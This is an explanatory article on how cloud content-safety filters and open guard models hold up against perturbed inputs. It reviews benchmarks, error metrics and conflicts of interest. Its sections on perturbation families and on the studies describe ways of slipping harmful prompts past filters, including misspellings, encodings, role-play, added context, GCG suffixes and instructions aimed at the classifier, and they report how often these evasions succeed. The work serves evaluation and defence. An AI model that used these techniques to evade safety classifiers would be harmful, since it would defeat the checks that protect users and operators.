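# Cloud content-safety filters and specialised guard models under adversarial inputs: what independent benchmarks show

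## The two kinds of filter and how their errors are counted

A content-safety filter is a program that checks text entering or leaving a large language model and labels it safe or unsafe. "Safe" means allowed under a policy, which is a written list of what counts as unsafe. A children's homework site needs a different policy from a publisher of crime fiction. Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose *POLY-GUARD* benchmark covers nineteen filters, point out that such training can be superficial, and that fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of data and computing power and adapts slowly when the rules change. A small filter outside the model is easier to update.

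A cloud-platform filter is a content-safety classifier that a cloud or API provider runs on its own machines. Customers send it text and get a result back, but the provider does not disclose the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Examples include Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor. A guard model is trained specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Anyone can usually download its weights and run it themselves. The best-known examples are Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard.

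A perturbed input is a text that someone has changed so that a filter may miss it, while its meaning or purpose stays recoverable. Published results need to be sorted by product and metric before they can show whether cloud-platform filters hold up worse against perturbed inputs than specialised guard models do. Two tests of "Azure" may have run different products, and two tests that report an "attack success rate" may have counted different things.

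### Where a filter sits and what it returns

A filter can check the user's prompt and block it before it reaches the model, check the model's answer before it reaches the user, or do both. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) therefore call these filters input-output safeguards in *BELLS*, a framework for testing them. They include systems that review logs afterwards as well as those that act in real time.

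An agent here is a model that can act through tools, for example to search a database or send an email. Tools give the filter two more places to check. Microsoft lists four "intervention points" for its Foundry platform: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output. At each point the filter can label the content and either block it or leave that decision to the developer's code, but for agents it can only label and block. An agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If the two scan for violence differently, only the agent's settings apply, and tool calls go unscanned unless those settings include them.

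A perturbed prompt may get past the input filter and lead the model to write an answer in plain language, which the output filter then catches. A benchmark that scores only the input filter therefore measures one layer of a product that may have two or more. Under the default settings for text models on Azure, Microsoft checks both prompts and completions (the model's answers) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It checks only prompts for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training.

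Filters differ in what they return. *MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Llama Guard generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token and, after "unsafe", lists the categories that the text violates. The version of OpenAI's moderation API in the same study returned a probability for each of eleven categories. Azure AI Content Safety, according to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, scores a text in each of four harm categories at 0, 2, 4 or 6, or on a finer scale from 0 to 7, and the customer's settings turn those scores into "accepted" or "rejected". According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock assigns a confidence level in each of six categories, and the customer chooses how strongly to filter each one.

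Severity is different from confidence, since a classifier can be nearly certain that one text is mildly hateful and unsure whether another is a serious threat. Kang and colleagues left out metrics that need a continuous score, explaining that many API-based filters, including Azure and Bedrock, expose no explicit score for how likely a text is to be unsafe. Azure's severity grades do let a tester try a handful of thresholds, which is more than a yes-or-no result allows but fewer than a continuous score would. For guard models built on language models, a tester can read off the probability of the word "unsafe", but Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that this probability is calibrated. If it were, about 80% of texts scored at 80% would be unsafe.

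Azure's threshold names can mislead. A Low threshold blocks the most, because it flags content of low severity and above, while a High threshold flags only the most severe content. Microsoft describes this behaviour correctly but then labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which is the wrong way round. The default threshold, Medium, lets text graded Low pass. When a benchmark reports that it ran Azure "at the low setting", readers may want to check which texts the setting let through.

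### The products and their names

Four cloud-platform filters come up most often:

- Azure AI Content Safety, from Microsoft, grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
- Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), filters six categories and comes in two tiers, Classic and Standard.
- Google Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses.
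- OpenAI's moderation API comes in an older text-only version and a newer "omni" version that also accepts images.

The guard models are more numerous. Sizes below are in parameters, the count of adjustable numbers in a model, and the versions are those that Kang and colleagues ran in 2025:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, began in 2023 as a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters; the benchmark covers every generation up to Llama Guard 4.
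- Granite Guardian, from IBM, appears at 3 and 5 billion parameters.
- WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, appears at 2 and 9 billion parameters.
- Aegis, from NVIDIA, has a "permissive" and a "defensive" version.
- MD-Judge, from the research group OpenSafetyLab, appears in two generations.

Google has products on both lists, so the distinction is between products rather than companies. One entry in the POLY-GUARD comparison, LLM Guard, fits neither list because it ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI serves through its API.

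Microsoft has two services with easily confused names. It deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027. The replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, works differently. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, Content Moderator makes a yes-or-no decision for each type of content, such as profanity or adult material, and its AI classifiers support only English. Content Safety uses several severity levels and covers many languages, though Microsoft trained and tested it specifically on eight. The old service also has a built-in list of forbidden terms, while the new one relies on language models and any list the customer adds. This matters for altered spellings, because a fixed list catches only the forms someone put on it. A robustness result for Content Moderator therefore does not apply to Content Safety.

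Microsoft itself blurs the two in places. When Jonathan (2026) asked *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety and Azure AI Foundry Guardrails* on the company's question forum, the forum's product label described Content Safety as "Previously known as Azure Content Moderator". A Microsoft moderator gave a clearer explanation, saying that Content Safety does the detecting and Foundry Guardrails is a layer on top that applies the same models automatically to a customer's traffic. Microsoft now markets the whole set as "Foundry Safety". Papers that name any of these products may have used the same underlying classifiers with different settings.

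It matters which tier of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails a test used. AWS introduced the Standard tier in June 2025, claiming in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) that it better detects "prompt and response variations" and defends more strongly against prompt attacks. AWS also describes Standard as more robust than Classic in *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither comes with an error rate. A test from before June 2025 measured the older detector. A later test may also have used Classic, because customers have to opt in to Standard by agreeing that AWS may process their text in more than one region.

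### Harmful content and prompt attacks

A content-safety classifier detects harmful subject matter, while a prompt-injection detector, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Meta's Prompt Guard, detects attempts to manipulate the model, whatever the subject. Prompt Shields is designed to detect both users' attempts to override the system's instructions or its safety training and hidden instructions in documents, emails or web pages that the model might follow when it processes the text. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists Prompt Shields and the text-analysis function that grades the four harms as separate entries, each with its own interface.

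A prompt can trigger one detector without triggering the other. For example, a blunt request for help with a violent crime is harmful but involves no manipulation. Tricking a customer-service bot into revealing its instructions is manipulation, though the prompt's content may be harmless.

Benchmarks often mix the two kinds of filter. Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research compared their own detector with Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation API and Azure AI Content Safety, among others. For Azure they used the jailbreak endpoint, which returns a single yes or no, rather than the four harm categories. They labelled all 2,690 prompts in their attack data "jailbreak": 512 plainly harmful requests; 512 prompts made by adding machine-optimised suffixes to such requests; 1,000 prompts from Gandalf, an educational game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password; and 666 jailbreak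 prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. A jailbreak detector is working as intended when it passes a plainly harmful request that contains no trick, and so is Llama Guard when it passes a request for a game password, but the scoring counts both as misses. The Azure results in that study are evidence about jailbreak detection and don't show how Azure's four harm categories compare with Llama Guard.

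AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists Bedrock's content-filter categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. A test that switches on "content filters" may therefore run detectors for harmful content and prompt attacks at once. Unless the testers recorded which category the input triggered, readers can't tell whether the filter detected the harmful content or the attack.

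A study can also understate Azure's protection. The default settings include a jailbreak check on prompts, so a study that calls only the four harm categories will miss part of what a customer with those settings has. The combined result is what matters to a buyer, but explaining why one classifier is weaker than another requires measuring harm classification and jailbreak detection separately.

### Precision, recall and the error rates

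All the usual measures come from four counts. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe text that the filter flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe text that it passes. A false positive (FP) is a safe text that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe text that it passes.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe inputs flagged |
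| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall | share of unsafe inputs passed |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe inputs flagged |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Papers often lead with F1 because it is a single number, but it can hide whether a filter misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. For example, on a test set of 200 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, a filter that flags everything has the same F1, about 0.67, as one that catches half of the unsafe prompts and raises no false alarms.

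| Filter | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0% | 100% |
| Catches half, no false alarms | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 50% | 0% |

The two filters have identical F1 scores. The first blocks every harmful prompt but also every legitimate user, which makes the product useless. The second blocks no legitimate users but lets half of the harmful prompts through.

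The tie also depends on having equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, because precision, and therefore F1, changes with the mix. The data that Cornacchia and colleagues collected contain 59,148 benign prompts and 2,690 attacks, a ratio of roughly 22 to 1. On that mix, the filter that flags everything would have a precision of about 4% and an F1 of 0.083, while the other filter's F1 would stay at 0.667. The FNR and FPR of both filters would stay the same, because each rate is calculated from only one class of prompt. F1 scores from benchmarks with different proportions of unsafe text therefore cannot be compared directly, even for the same filter. Kang and colleagues use recall and FPR alongside F1, so a reader can calculate the FNR by subtracting recall from 1.

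FNR and FPR should be read together, because a customer can usually lower one by accepting a higher rate of the other. The threshold or sensitivity setting that determines this trade-off is called the filter's operating point, and an error rate means little unless the operating point is reported with it.

### The level of error and the loss under attack

"Robust" can mean that a filter misses few harmful inputs under attack, or that its performance changes little under attack. Robustness loss measures the second as the rise in a filter's FNR from the unperturbed to the perturbed versions of the same inputs. Filters can rank in opposite orders under the two meanings.

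Suppose we test two filters on 100 unsafe prompts, then perturb the prompts and test again. Filter A catches 90 prompts in the first test and 70 in the second. Filter B catches 40 and then 36. Suppose also that neither filter catches a perturbed prompt if it missed the original.

| | Caught before | Caught after | FNR before | FNR after | Robustness loss | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
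| Filter A | 90 | 70 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 22% |
| Filter B | 40 | 36 | 60% | 64% | 4 points | 10% |

Filter B loses less than filter A by either measure of loss, but it lets through 64 of the 100 perturbed prompts, compared with 30 for filter A. A filter can therefore look more robust and still protect less. Part of the reason is that B's FNR could not have risen by more than 40 points under any attack. A filter that flags nothing has a robustness loss of zero.

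Attack success rate, or ASR, can land on either side of this divide depending on its denominator. In its broad form it is the share of all attacked unsafe inputs that pass:

ASR (all inputs) = attacked unsafe inputs that pass / all attacked unsafe inputs

This is the same number as the FNR after perturbation, so A scores 30% and B 64%, and lower is better. Some studies count only the inputs that the filter caught in the first place:

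ASR (caught inputs) = initially caught inputs that pass after the attack / inputs caught before the attack

Now A scores 22% and B 10%, which reverses their order. The second version isolates the effect of the perturbation by leaving out prompts that would have passed anyway, but it doesn't account for how many prompts each filter caught to begin with. If a paper reports a single ASR without its denominator, readers can't tell which filter did better.

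The assumption about newly caught prompts matters for the second version. A classifier can flag a string because it looks odd, so perturbation sometimes makes it catch a prompt it had missed. If filter A's 70 catches after the attack were 65 old ones and 5 new ones, it would have lost 25 of its original 90, or 28%, though its FNR would still be 30%. Testers can't work this out from the totals alone and have to follow each prompt from its original to its altered form.

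In a third usage, common in jailbreak research, "success" means that the language model complied with a harmful request. This depends on the model as much as on the filter, because the model may refuse a prompt that the filter let through. This success rate therefore cannot be used as the filter's FNR.

### Families of perturbation

Most changes that testers make to a text fall into six families. Spelling changes alter characters or spacing so that a word no longer has the form the classifier learned, though a person can still read it. Encoding rewrites the text in another notation that a capable language model can decode. Indirect wording avoids telltale words and conveys the request through paraphrase or implication. Role-play framing presents the request as part of a story or as the words of an assigned character. Added context surrounds the request with other material that makes the classifier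 more likely to label it safe. Optimised strings are sequences that a computer search finds by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that work best.

Tests often combine several of these. Kang and colleagues started from three strategies of the added-context type: a made-up change to the list of risk categories, an unrelated reasoning task that diverts the classifier, and instructions addressed to the classifier itself. They then refined the added text using feedback from a model, with two automated methods for improving attack prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN. A guard model is an obvious target for instructions addressed to the classifier, because it is usually a language model and inherits the tendency to follow instructions. Their effect on a platform filter is harder to predict, because the provider does not disclose its design. An attack can work better against one kind of filter than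 the other, so a gap between their results can reflect the choice of attack as well as the quality of the filters.

For optimised strings, it also matters which model they were optimised against. Cornacchia and colleagues generated their suffixes by running Greedy Coordinate Gradient against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and revising each suffix until the chatbot stopped refusing. That search did not involve a filter, so the resulting strings are an easier test for a filter than text from an attacker who can query it and adjust the text after each rejection.

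## Which benchmarks tested both kinds, and who ran them

To show whether cloud-platform filters are less robust than guard models, a benchmark has to run at least one of each on the same perturbed inputs. Its results are more credible if the people who ran it had no commercial interest in the outcome. Six published comparisons meet some of these conditions.

Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proposed a new filter, MoJE, and used existing filters as baselines. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did the same for their own filter in *RigorLLM*. POLY-GUARD, by Kang and colleagues, is also titled GuardSet-X (PolyGuard, without the hyphen, is another group's guard model). In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh tested security tools that companies add to chatbots. Wavestone, a consultancy, produced the undated *Benchmark of AI guardrails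 solutions*. The newest benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), is the successor to BELLS and evaluated 33 systems from 17 developers.

| Study | Cloud-platform filters | Guard models | Perturbed inputs | Metric | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI moderation, Perspective | Llama Guard | Yes, for both kinds | F1, detection rate | Authors' own filter in the test; Amazon research award |
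| Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024 | Azure (jailbreak endpoint), OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard, ProtectAI's injection detector | Yes, for both kinds | Recall, precision, FPR | Authors' own filter in the test; employer is IBM |
| Kang and colleagues, 2025 | Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard, Granite Guardian, WildGuard and others | Yes, but for no cloud-platform filter | F1, recall, FPR, ASR on caught inputs | Virtue AI employs two authors and is a funder |
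| Palit and Woods, 2025 | Azure Prompt Shields | None alone; open toolkits such as LLM Guard and Vigil | Yes, without the originals | Recall, FPR, F1, ASR | None declared |
| Wavestone, undated | Azure, Bedrock, Model Armor | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Yes, but for cloud-platform filters only | F1, share blocked | Consultancy; no statement on partnerships |
| Waibl and colleagues, 2026 | Azure | Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and others | Yes, but only for attack detectors and general-purpose models | Detection rate, FPR, latency, cost | None declared; UK government grant |

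Wavestone attacked three filters from cloud platforms. Kang and colleagues attacked five filters, none of them from a cloud platform. Their design made it hard to include one, because they attacked only examples that all the filters had already caught. Azure's recall on the finance examples was zero, so including Azure would have left nothing to attack in that domain.

### Who counts as independent

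A benchmark counts as independent here if no one who wrote or funded it sells any of the filters compared or a rival to them. Two benchmarks clearly don't qualify. *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) ranks more than twenty products and was published by Guardrails AI, which makes such products. Waibl and colleagues note that the company's own entries lead most categories. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) comes from Enkrypt AI and compares the company's own product with Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI's moderation API and Guardrails AI. It also lists no downloadable guard model among the products compared, so it would not belong in the table even if it were independent.

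Most of POLY-GUARD's authors work at universities, but two of the nine, Minzhou Pan and Bo Li, list Virtue AI as an affiliation, and the company is also listed among the funders. Virtue AI sells security products for AI systems, including guardrails, which makes it a rival to every company in the comparison. POLY-GUARD therefore fails the test of independence. However, Virtue AI's interest doesn't obviously favour one kind of filter over the other. None of its products is among the nineteen filters tested, and as a newcomer to the market it gains if all the established filters look weak. POLY-GUARD's overall finding that filters fail therefore calls for more caution than its ranking of them.

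IBM employs the MoJE team and also makes Granite Guardian, so that study is not independent either. Yuan and colleagues had several public grants and an Amazon research award, and one author worked at Salesforce. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, which they did not test. A grant like that seems a weaker source of bias than wanting one's own method to win, which affects academics as much as companies.

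Consultancies can have a conflict of interest because they may earn fees from installing the products they review. A firm that partners with Microsoft, Amazon or Google has a reason to find that the platform's built-in filter is good enough. Wavestone concludes that the cloud providers' filters are "among the best performers" but does not say whether it is a partner of any of them. Readers should ask whether it is before relying on the ranking.

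Independent testers also depend on makers' cooperation. Palit and Woods identified thirteen tools, nine of them closed, but could test only seven, including Azure, because most makers of closed products did not take part. Cloud-platform filters are easier to test without the maker's approval than many specialist products, since anyone with an account can send them text.

A benchmark run by people with nothing to sell can still be biased. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97% and beat every other system by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues had used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and they concluded that the filter was recognising the style of a related model. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the filter's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. A guard model built on the same family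 as a benchmark's text generator could benefit in the same way.

### The first comparisons: new filters and their baselines

Researchers first compared the two kinds because they needed baselines for their own filters. RigorLLM combines Llama Guard's verdict with that of a second classifier, which looks up the labelled examples closest in meaning to the input. It also adds a "safe suffix", a string optimised to counteract attacks. To test it, Yuan and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, through each filter five times: once unaltered, three times with different strings from the Greedy Coordinate Gradient method (GCG), and once with text from AutoDAN. The table gives the share detected at the default thresholds.

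| Filter | Unaltered | GCG 1 | GCG 2 | GCG 3 | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 6% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Perspective | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 84% | 79% | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| RigorLLM | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard's robustness loss reached 19 points, but it still caught at least 65 of the 100 requests under every attack. The loss for OpenAI's filter was at most 5 points because it never caught more than 5 requests.

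Most of that gap existed before the attack, and part of it comes from differences in what each filter's policy covers. The OpenAI categories in this study cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so a request for help with hacking may fall outside them. On a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, its filter had a higher F1 than Llama Guard, at 0.765 against 0.738. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Llama Guard's F1 was much higher, at 0.609 against 0.221.

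RigorLLM's near-perfect results deserve less trust. Its developers searched for the settings that gave the best performance and trained it partly on held-out samples from the two F1 datasets. They also optimised its safe suffix using GCG and the chatbot Vicuna-7B, the same method and model that produced one of the attack strings. The baselines had no such preparation. The team did not test RigorLLM against text designed to beat it, and acknowledges that such an attack might succeed in the future.

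MoJE shows what can happen to an author's advantage on new data. It is a set of simple classifiers that count words, one for each known type of attack. On test data drawn from the same collections as its training data, it caught 90% of attacks. ProtectAI's detector caught 57%, Azure's jailbreak endpoint 44%, Llama Guard 36% and OpenAI's moderation API 5%. Cornacchia and colleagues then tried three collections that MoJE had not seen:

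| Filter | AART | AttaQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE, original | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| MoJE, retrained with these collections | 94% | 60% | 47% |
| Llama Guard | 84% | 85% | 78% |
| OpenAI moderation | 16% | 40% | 33% |
| Azure, jailbreak endpoint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original MoJE's performance collapsed on the new questions. Azure, which had beaten Llama Guard in the first set of results, caught none of them, probably because they contained no trick for it to detect. Either set of results alone would mislead a reader about how well Azure works.

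The MoJE team probably scored the paid services on a smaller, balanced sample of its data, in which case even the recall figures for cloud filters and guard models don't come from quite the same prompts. Attacks make up about 4% of the full data, so a filter that catches 5% of them and raises no false alarms should be right about 96% of the time. OpenAI's API fits that description, yet its reported accuracy is 52%. That figure and Azure's 72% make sense if about half of the prompts were attacks, whereas the accuracies of Llama Guard and ProtectAI's detector match the full data.

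When a team tests other filters as baselines for its own, the results are weak evidence of how well those filters perform, because the team has good reason to tune its own filter and little reason to find the best settings, endpoint or policy match for the others. Comparing two baselines with each other is somewhat more reliable than comparing either with the new method, though RigorLLM contains Llama Guard, so its makers had some stake in that model.

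### Benchmarks without a product

Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published GuardBench in 2024. According to Waibl and colleagues, it combines 40 safety datasets for testing guard models but reports neither cost nor latency and predates the current generation of filters. Kang and colleagues point out that it inherits the flaws of the datasets it collects. Neither group mentions a cloud service in describing GuardBench. It helps in choosing between guard models but does not compare them with platform filters.

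BELLS-O includes a platform filter. The original BELLS project, by Dorn and colleagues, focused on detectors of jailbreaks and hallucinations, and the new version adds content moderation. Its moderation test has 1,400 prompts, with 100 in each of eleven harm categories and 300 benign. The set leaves out borderline cases, which makes it easier than real traffic. The best guard model, Qwen3Guard in strict mode, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Granite Guardian caught 93.1% of harmful prompts.

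For the jailbreak test, Waibl and colleagues altered 720 of those prompts with thirteen techniques, including encoding, role-play, ASCII art and added context, to produce 6,406 versions. They tested each specialised system only on its main purpose, so the altered prompts went to five dedicated attack detectors and to general-purpose models asked to judge harm. They tested content classifiers such as Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard 4 only on the unaltered prompts.

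The detectors that were tested on jailbreaks raised many false alarms. Lakera Guard, a specialist company's service, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks on average across four datasets but flagged 81.9% of benign requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Every dedicated detector flagged more than a quarter of such requests. Waibl and colleagues infer that these systems respond to the form of an attack rather than to harmful intent.

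The prompts for a paired test of Azure and Llama Guard already exist, and other researchers can request access to them. Running content classifiers on both versions of the prompts would measure each classifier's robustness loss. The test would not cover optimised strings, because BELLS-O excludes attacks that a search has tailored to a particular model.

### The missing combination

Five of the six studies in the table tested both kinds of filter. Only RigorLLM and MoJE, which both propose new filters, also gave both kinds the same perturbed inputs. BELLS-O and the Edinburgh study, the only two with no declared commercial interest, did not.

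The Edinburgh study comes closest to testing both kinds, if toolkits count as guard models. Palit and Woods excluded stand-alone classifiers such as Meta's Prompt Guard but tested LLM Guard and Vigil, open toolkits that include trained detectors. They used 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 benign. Some attacks used encodings such as Base64, while others split the harmful text into pieces or misspelled it.

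Azure Prompt Shields missed 64% of the malicious prompts, compared with 48% for Vigil and 40% for LLM Guard. It wrongly flagged 7% of benign prompts, compared with 9% for Vigil and 12% for LLM Guard. The difference between 7% and 12% is seven prompts. When the testers put the application's own instructions in front of each prompt, Azure missed 52% and Vigil 58%, reversing their order. LLM Guard missed 44% but flagged 36% of benign prompts.

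Without those instructions, 93% of attacks from PromptMap, a tool whose methods include misspelling, got past Azure, 90% got past Vigil and 88% got past LLM Guard. Palit and Woods warn that the results for individual attack sources have low statistical power. They also had no unaltered version of each attack, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the perturbation. None of these figures cover Azure's harm categories.

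## How far apart the two kinds are before any attack

A comparison under attack needs a baseline, because the detection rate of a filter that already misses most unsafe text can't fall much further. POLY-GUARD is the largest source of baseline results that covers both kinds of filter. Kang and colleagues ran nineteen filters on it: fourteen guard models, Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, both versions of OpenAI's moderation API, and LLM Guard on top of GPT-4o.

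### What POLY-GUARD contains

Organisations that make safety benchmarks often draw up their own list of harms. Kang and colleagues started instead from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The sources include the rules of Instagram and X, the codes of conduct of companies such as Google and Amazon, guidance from the US Treasury on AI in finance, and the EU AI Act. They turned these documents into test items in four steps:

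1. An automated web agent collected the documents. A language model such as GPT-4o then extracted each concrete prohibition, split up compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the rest into risk categories. This produced over 1,000 rules in over 400 categories.
2. Language models with little or no safety training wrote texts that break a given rule. The instructions asked for a range from blatant violations to veiled ones.
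3. A model rewrote each unsafe text with as few edits as possible, so that the subject stayed the same but the purpose became harmless, such as education, defence or satire.
4. Models turned both versions into several formats: plain statements, questions and instructions to a chatbot, and conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually.

POLY-GUARD contains more than 100,000 items, about half of them safe. The pairing in step 3 makes the test hard. For example, a post selling forged vaccination cards might become a post warning readers about people who sell them. A filter that reacts to the words "forged vaccination cards" will flag both, which counts as one correct detection and one false positive. False-positive rates on POLY-GUARD are therefore probably much higher than in a customer's normal traffic, where most messages have nothing to do with crime or abuse.

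Labels depend on how a text was made, so some may be wrong. A model instructed to change as little as possible may produce a "safe" text that a reasonable moderator would still remove. If a sensitive filter flags that text, the flag wrongly counts as a false alarm.

The broad range of policies matters more for comparing the two kinds of filter. The human-resources rules forbid things like taking improper gifts, hiding a conflict of interest and trading on inside information, none of which falls under the four harms that Azure grades. Kang and colleagues kept each filter's default configuration. A buyer can therefore learn from a low Azure score in finance or human resources that the standard product doesn't cover those rules, but can learn little about how well Azure detects the harms it was built for.

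### The scores on unaltered text

The paper's main results table has twelve columns because it splits social media into three (messaging, community and streaming platforms) and regulation and human resources into two each. The table below gives each filter's lowest and highest F1 across those columns, multiplied by 100, and its FNR in three of them.

| Filter | Kind | F1, lowest to highest | FNR, messaging | FNR, finance | FNR, cybersecurity |
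|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Cloud platform | 0 to 20.7 | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| OpenAI moderation (omni) | Cloud platform | 0.3 to 59.1 | 85% | 91% | 53% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Cloud platform | 28.3 to 80.2 | 72% | 47% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 0 to 26.8 | 97% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 5.3 to 83.5 | 45% | 39% | 24% |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 55.0 to 86.5 | 15% | 23% | 14% |
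| Granite Guardian 3B | Guard model | 63.8 to 90.4 | 18% | 14% | 10% |

The best guard models perform far better than the best cloud-platform filter. In finance, Granite Guardian 3B missed 14% of the unsafe items, Bedrock missed 47% and Azure missed all of them.

However, the two kinds overlap a great deal. Bedrock has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 in seven of the twelve columns. Bedrock's average F1 across the twelve columns is 51, which is higher than seven of the fourteen guard models and lower than the other seven. Azure averages 6, the same as ShieldGemma 2B, and the first version of MD-Judge averages less than 4.

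A newer version of a guard model can also do worse than an older one on some content. On the items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of 64.4 and Llama Guard 4 has 6.0. On Instagram, Llama Guard 4 does better overall, with an average F1 of 60.5 against 48.5. Kang and colleagues also found that Llama Guard's F1 for hate speech on Instagram peaked with the third generation and then fell slightly.

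The paper's reference list has access dates of May 2025, so the Bedrock results almost certainly predate the Standard tier. They are still the most detailed public figures comparing Bedrock with many guard models.

The format of the text also affects the scores. Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single statements and requests in the code and cybersecurity domains, leaving out five filters that scored too low for a meaningful comparison. Of the remaining fourteen, twelve did better on conversations about code and thirteen on those about cybersecurity. The researchers suggest that the extra context, including the chatbot's replies, helps a filter recognise what the user wants. A company that sends its filter one message at a time may see more misses than these averages imply.

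### Calculating precision from F1 and recall

The main results table gives F1 and recall but not precision, so it doesn't show directly how often a filter's flags are right. A reader can work this out by rearranging the formula for F1, with P for precision and R for recall:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

In the messaging column, Azure has an F1 of 0.202 and a recall of 0.127. The formula gives a precision of 0.202 × 0.127 / (0.254 − 0.202), or about 49%. For the smallest Llama Guard 3, which has 1 billion parameters, it gives about 50%. Half of the items in POLY-GUARD are unsafe, so on this calculation neither filter's flags are more accurate than random flagging.

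This is wrong for Azure. The paper's appendix lists recall and FPR for individual platforms, and on balanced data, precision is recall / (recall + FPR). The table compares the two methods for the messaging column, which averages Instagram and X.

| Filter | Precision from F1 and recall | Precision on Instagram | Precision on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 79% | 86% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 65% | 77% | 77% |
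| Llama Guard 3 8B | 80% | 87% | 88% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 63% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 49% |

Azure flags few posts, but it is usually right when it does. Its F1 can't be calculated from its average precision and recall, because each platform's F1 is an average of the scores for separate risk categories, 23 for Instagram and 14 for X. When a filter's recall varies a lot between categories, as Azure's does, this average is usually lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

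A small drop in F1 is enough to ruin the calculation when recall is low. On balanced data:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR)

With a recall of 12.7%, a filter that raises no false alarms has an F1 of 22.5, only about two points above the 20.3 of one that flags at random. Azure's average recall and false-positive rate on the two platforms would give an F1 of 22.1. Averaging over categories lowered it to 20.2, which made a fairly precise filter look as if it flagged at random. For Granite Guardian 3B, with a recall of 81.6%, the corresponding F1 scores are 89.9 and 62.0, so a small distortion matters little and the two ways of calculating F1 agree.

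The formula is therefore usable for filters with high recall, but when recall is low, readers need the actual false-positive rates, which can also contain errors. On Instagram, the rates given for OpenAI's older, text-only API are identical to those for the newer one in all 23 categories and don't fit the older API's F1 scores, probably because someone copied the wrong row.

### Does the smaller Llama Guard beat the larger one?

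The appendix confirms the bad result for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It flagged 43.9% of unsafe Instagram posts and 44.3% of safe ones. On X, it flagged 44.3% of unsafe posts and 45.2% of safe ones. These rates are so close that a flag from this filter doesn't help you tell whether a post is unsafe.

Kang and colleagues nevertheless report that the 1B model beats the 8B model, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423. They use this as evidence that larger guard models are not always better, and that a small one with comprehensive safety training may be more efficient.

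The 1B model's higher average F1 doesn't show that it is the better filter. On balanced data, a filter that flags a share p of all items at random has an F1 of 2p / (1 + 2p). If it flags 44% of items, its F1 is 46.8, and the 1B model scores 46.7 in the messaging column. In every other column, the 1B model's F1 is also within one point of what random flagging would produce at the same recall. The 8B model is clearly the better filter on Instagram, where it caught 45.3% of unsafe posts, about as many as the 1B model, but flagged only 6.6% of safe ones. Its average F1 is lower because it flags very little in domains such as code and human resources, and a filter that flags very little can have a lower F1 than one that flags at random.

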